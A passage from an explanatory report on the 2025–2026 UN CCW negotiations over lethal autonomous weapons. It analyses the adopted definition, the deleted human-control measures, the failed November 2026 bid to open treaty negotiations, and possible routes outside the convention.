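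In den Bosch addressed the phrase **"loss of life"** in the same statement. He explained that "capable of" also governs the manner of the attack, so a weapon that could kill counts even when it kills nobody. Without that explanation, the phrase might cover only attacks in which somebody dies, and an army could send a munition against an unattended radar and claim that it had not used a lethal autonomous weapon. The explanation is not in the paragraph itself, though Colombia and Ireland later cited it as part of the outcome. A machine that could only injure people or damage equipment now seems to fall outside the definition, whereas the December wording would have included it.

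**"Without intervention."** The December draft linked the lack of human intervention to identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Without that link, a government could argue that an operator who watches a gun and can switch it off is intervening. The argument is weak, because a person who only watches has not yet intervened, and the gun can still fire without him.

The report also excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target or group of targets and the timing. This resembles the American category of semi-autonomous weapons and could be abused in the same way, by a planner who calls every radar in a valley a "group". In den Bosch tried to prevent this too by saying that a specific group means targets that people have identified for themselves, such as a particular formation. If people set only a category and the system finds the members,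 the system is still covered.

The case remains doubtful if the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The officers identified the formation, but the drones have to find the tanks again and attack them at moments nobody chose.

The definition applies fairly clearly to the three systems. It covers the Phalanx in automatic mode, because the gun can fire at helicopters and small boats as well as at missiles. It also covers the Harpy, because its signal library lists characteristics rather than particular radars that the planners have found. It does not cover target-listing software as long as an officer chooses the target and the time of the strike. But if an army connected such software to munitions that attacked the people on its list without further approval, the software and the munitions together would be an autonomous weapon. The phrase "operating together" probably makes that easier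 to argue than "functionally integrated" did.

### What happened to the measures on human control

The December draft by the GGE on LAWS listed five measures states should take to ensure human judgement and control. The adopted versions below come from 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the official documents, and from what delegates said afterwards.

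| Measure in December 2025 | Result in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, a human assessment of the law, and due regard for ethics | The chain of command survived, the reference to ethics did not |
| Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of attacks | Survived as "appropriate" limits on scale, types of target, duration and area |
| No significant change to the mission by the system itself without a person | Dropped |
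| Timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself | Weakened to what is feasible |
| A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects | Apparently dropped, apart from the general limit on area |

The limits on targets, time and place are the most useful part of what survived because they restrict what a weapon can do after people release it. The report sets no figures for them. The Japanese summary does not mention the number of attacks separately, though "scale" may include it.

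These limits depend heavily on the measure that delegates dropped. If a commander restricts a munition to one valley for one hour, but its software may extend the search to the next valley when it finds nothing, the restriction means little. The December draft would have required a person to approve that change. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that Norway and France both listed this requirement among the omissions from the final text.

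The requirement seems to have survived until the last day. On the Friday, Turkey stated for the record that a paragraph on mission parameters should not rule out automatic navigation or self-protection within limits a person had authorised. This was a reasonable concern, since a drone may have to swerve to avoid a missile. Delegates could have addressed this concern by exempting navigation while still requiring approval for new targets or a larger area.

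The weaker rule on deactivation makes less practical difference. Nobody can reliably recall a Harpy munition, but even the December draft would have accepted it because it destroys itself if it finds no radar.

The clause on military objects could have mattered more. Read literally, it meant that states should not use autonomous weapons against people, which is close to the ban that the Red Cross proposes. It had probably been removed before the final week. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement of 1 September, lists the main components of the control paragraph and does not include a restriction to military objects. The organisation asked for a ban on weapons that target people but was willing to leave it for later negotiations.

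### Other deletions

The December draft would have prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if people could not anticipate and limit its effects in an attack, as required by international humanitarian law (IHL). Brazil complained that the final report omits this prohibition. The Red Cross said a ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support throughout the three years. The clause went no further than "as required by IHL", so a government that considers existing law sufficient had little reason to object to it. Its removal suggests that governments disagree about what the law requires.

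In den Bosch himself removed the clause on manufacturing and stockpiling. He explained, according to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, that some delegations would not accept "shall", because it is treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. He left the subject for possible negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the text over it.

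The group also dropped a demand that states review a weapon again after changing it, such as when a software update lets a drone choose its own targets. The United States said the group had needed more time to agree on when and how such reviews should take place.

Human Rights Watch also criticised the removal of all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Leo had demanded traceability, among other things, in his encyclical. Brazil said that reliability, predictability and traceability had been in every earlier version of the rolling text, but the December draft does not contain those words, so they must have been added or restored in 2026. Ireland more accurately traced them to the draft of 5 June.

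The report does keep measures against biased data and automation bias. It also repeats that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

### "Control and human judgment"

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that in March 2026 the American delegation refused to accept "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations rejected this as too weak. "Care" describes an attitude, and a careful officer can still release a weapon that nobody can then stop.

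In September delegates settled on "control and human judgment". The United States thus accepted the word "control", but "human" now qualifies only "judgment". Human Rights Watch had asked that week for "human" to qualify both words. Engineers do speak of computers that control a weapon, so a government could use this wording to argue that automatic safeguards are enough.

According to Italy, the text allows people to exercise judgment and control directly or indirectly. Planners who limit a Harpy's patrol before launch would presumably be exercising indirect control. Turkey said that the report does not require constant direct human control at every phase, and that its references to control create no legal standard beyond existing law.

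Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the text. Austria said a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. The American objection to "human control" is well documented, but the public record does not show who requested most of the other deletions, because delegates discussed the paragraphs on control in closed evening meetings.

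### The chair's defence and the criticism

The following week, in den Bosch presented the report to the committee preparing the November conference and called it "a monumental result". He reminded delegates that his task had been to find what all of them could accept, and that every delegation had made difficult concessions. He said the deletions did not mean the work was over. Germany had wanted more but judged the result excellent, given the many ways the talks could have failed.

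The Red Cross welcomed the statement that control and human judgment are necessary, but objected that the report mostly restates general rules and gives little specific guidance to those who build and use the weapons. It called this "a missed opportunity", though "far from a dead end".

Both assessments are fair. The definition is a gain because states had failed to agree on one for over a decade and cannot easily write rules without it. But the report gives an officer little guidance beyond the existing law of war. Turkey accepted the report only on the understanding that it creates no new obligations, and stated for the record that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, so the consensus left the main dispute open.

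Still, supporters of a treaty thought they had enough to start negotiating. A group of African states had joined the call for negotiations in March, and by September Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. The Red Cross delegate said that the group had finished its mandate and argued that the only sensible next step was to write the instrument.

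### Proposals for the November conference

António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric had renewed their joint appeal in August, but their 2026 deadline could no longer be met. The most the conference could do was start negotiations. Austria, Cuba and Panama all cited the appeal in September when they asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol.

Governments arrived with very different plans. The first plan in the table came from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. The second came from Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee on the subject and published his draft on 23 October (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

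| Plan | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | A text whose legal status is still open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The seven states argued that diplomats should settle the remaining disagreements while negotiating, instead of repeating the same discussions. France could accept negotiations but was ready to compromise. Singapore warned that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out. India wanted the group to keep deliberating and to compare how states apply the agreed elements at home.

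### The conference of 16 to 21 November

Russia blocked the conference's agenda on Monday, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter account sympathetic to a treaty. The official final document confirms that the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, but does not name the objecting state or give its reasons. In September Russia had opposed adding gender and explosive weapons in populated areas to the conference's subjects. It had also made its acceptance of the experts' rules of procedure conditional on campaigners not accusing states. Either dispute may have continued at the November conference.

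Support for a treaty still grew during the week. At the halfway point, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously as states "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument. Even on that description they would be a large majority, but a single objection was enough to stop them.

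Løvold reconstructs how the wording weakened behind closed doors:

1. Schialer's plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had clear majority support early in the week.
2. By Thursday evening its main provisions were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
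3. On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", although few delegates seemed to know what that meant.
4. During the night the protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding parts, at first with a presumption that it would be a protocol, and then without one.
5. At about two in the morning the text still called on states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
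6. By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a *Guardian* report that the talks ended just before five on Saturday morning. The conference officially closed on 20 November.

As 日本時事新聞 reports it, the official document confirms the main points of these accounts. The experts are to produce, by consensus, an instrument "without prejudging its nature", and the word "negotiate" does not appear. The instrument is to set out the principles and requirements of humanitarian law that apply to these weapons, and how states should carry them out, so Løvold's description of it as having "no clear content" goes too far. The experts must also consider whether the law needs further development. In 2028 they will recommend a legal form for the text, including whether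 states should adopt it as a binding protocol.

"Collapse" likewise describes only the attempt to open treaty negotiations, since the conference also endorsed the September elements. The experts' previous mandate was to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument (UNODA, 2025), and they now have to write the instrument itself. That is some progress, and it explains why the Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the result a "significant step forward". But the experts will have only 20 days of meetings over two years, a third fewer than they needed to agree on the elements.

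The wording does not rule out a treaty. The CCW's 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war also began as a mandate for an "instrument", although in that case states had agreed to negotiate. The experts will again decide by consensus, so the United States or Russia can block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028, just as they could block negotiations in 2026.

The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The seven states, too, could have vetoed the weak text. In September, Brazil and Ireland had said they would not accept a mere extension of the old discussions. The seven states may have let the text pass because it goes slightly further than that and keeps a protocol possible.

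### American and Russian reasons

In a working paper of 4 November, the United States repeated the arguments that states can revise voluntary rules easily and apply them at once, and that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians. It added that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

The argument about speed is not very convincing here. The Americans proposed to finish their first version by the end of 2029, at least a year after Schialer's plan would have produced a draft protocol. Ratification would have taken longer, but governments could have started following the protocol's rules in the meantime.

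Russia's objection was broader, because it still considered existing law sufficient. In September its delegate accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with that law, but wanted each state to choose its own form of control. Russia could therefore accept the term "human control", which the Americans had rejected in March, as long as it could define the term for itself.

According to Løvold, the head of the Russian delegation told others that Moscow had not instructed him to accept any negotiations. This account rests on informal conversations, and some delegates suspected that the claim was a bargaining tactic. The two governments may also have benefited from each other's position, since a state that prefers a non-binding text loses nothing when another refuses to negotiate at all.

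### Routes around the veto

Supporters of a treaty have three main ways to proceed without the consent of every CCW state.

One of them stays within the convention. Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol, and if a majority agrees, the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference to consider it. In September, Panama suggested exploring this option. A majority of the 128 parties is 65, fewer than the 70 that Human Rights Watch had counted in favour of negotiations. But CCW states have always adopted protocols by consensus, so the conference might end in the same deadlock.

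A group of governments could also write its own treaty, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. In May 1996 CCW states agreed only to restrict anti-personnel mines. That October Canada invited governments to return within about a year to sign a complete ban. They wrote the treaty in Oslo, under rules that allowed a vote, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa in December 1997.

The history of cluster munitions is even closer to the present case. These weapons scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and some of the bombs don't explode until a civilian touches them. In November 2006 a CCW review conference could agree only on further expert discussions about them. Norway then announced separate talks, which produced a convention in May 2008, and 94 states signed it that December. The seven states that led those talks included the Holy See, Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand.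 The last four also belong to the group that wanted a protocol on autonomous weapons within a year.

The treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions were negotiated quickly, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025. A ban on autonomous weapons would also be harder to verify than one on mines, because inspectors can count mines and watch an army destroy them.

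Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* argues that when states banned mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, they refused to leave some types unregulated. The mine treaty is a poor example, because it bans mines designed to explode when a person comes near or touches them but not mines meant for vehicles. Governments could similarly start with autonomous weapons that target people and leave ship's guns and radar-hunting munitions for later. They would need a narrower definition than the one adopted in September, which covers all of these weapons.

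The General Assembly is the remaining route to a treaty. It decides by majority, and in 2017 a conference it convened adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, though no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty. On 29 October 2026, the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW parties to move to negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. A treaty negotiated through the Assembly could also cover policing and border control, which the CCW largely leaves aside.

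These votes do not show that 163 governments would support negotiations outside the CCW. South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate but warned against moving the subject to another forum, and South Korea also opposed splitting the work between forums. 日本時事新聞 explains that a country like Japan might hesitate because, if China, Russia, North Korea and the United States stayed out, a separate treaty would bind Japan without restricting its neighbours' weapons. A separate treaty would therefore have clearer rules but include fewer of the major military powers, all of which can take part in the CCW and block its decisions.

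The morning after the conference, Løvold concluded that governments serious about protecting people will now have to act outside the CCW. By early December, none appeared to have announced a separate treaty conference. The experts meet again in Geneva on 1 March 2027.
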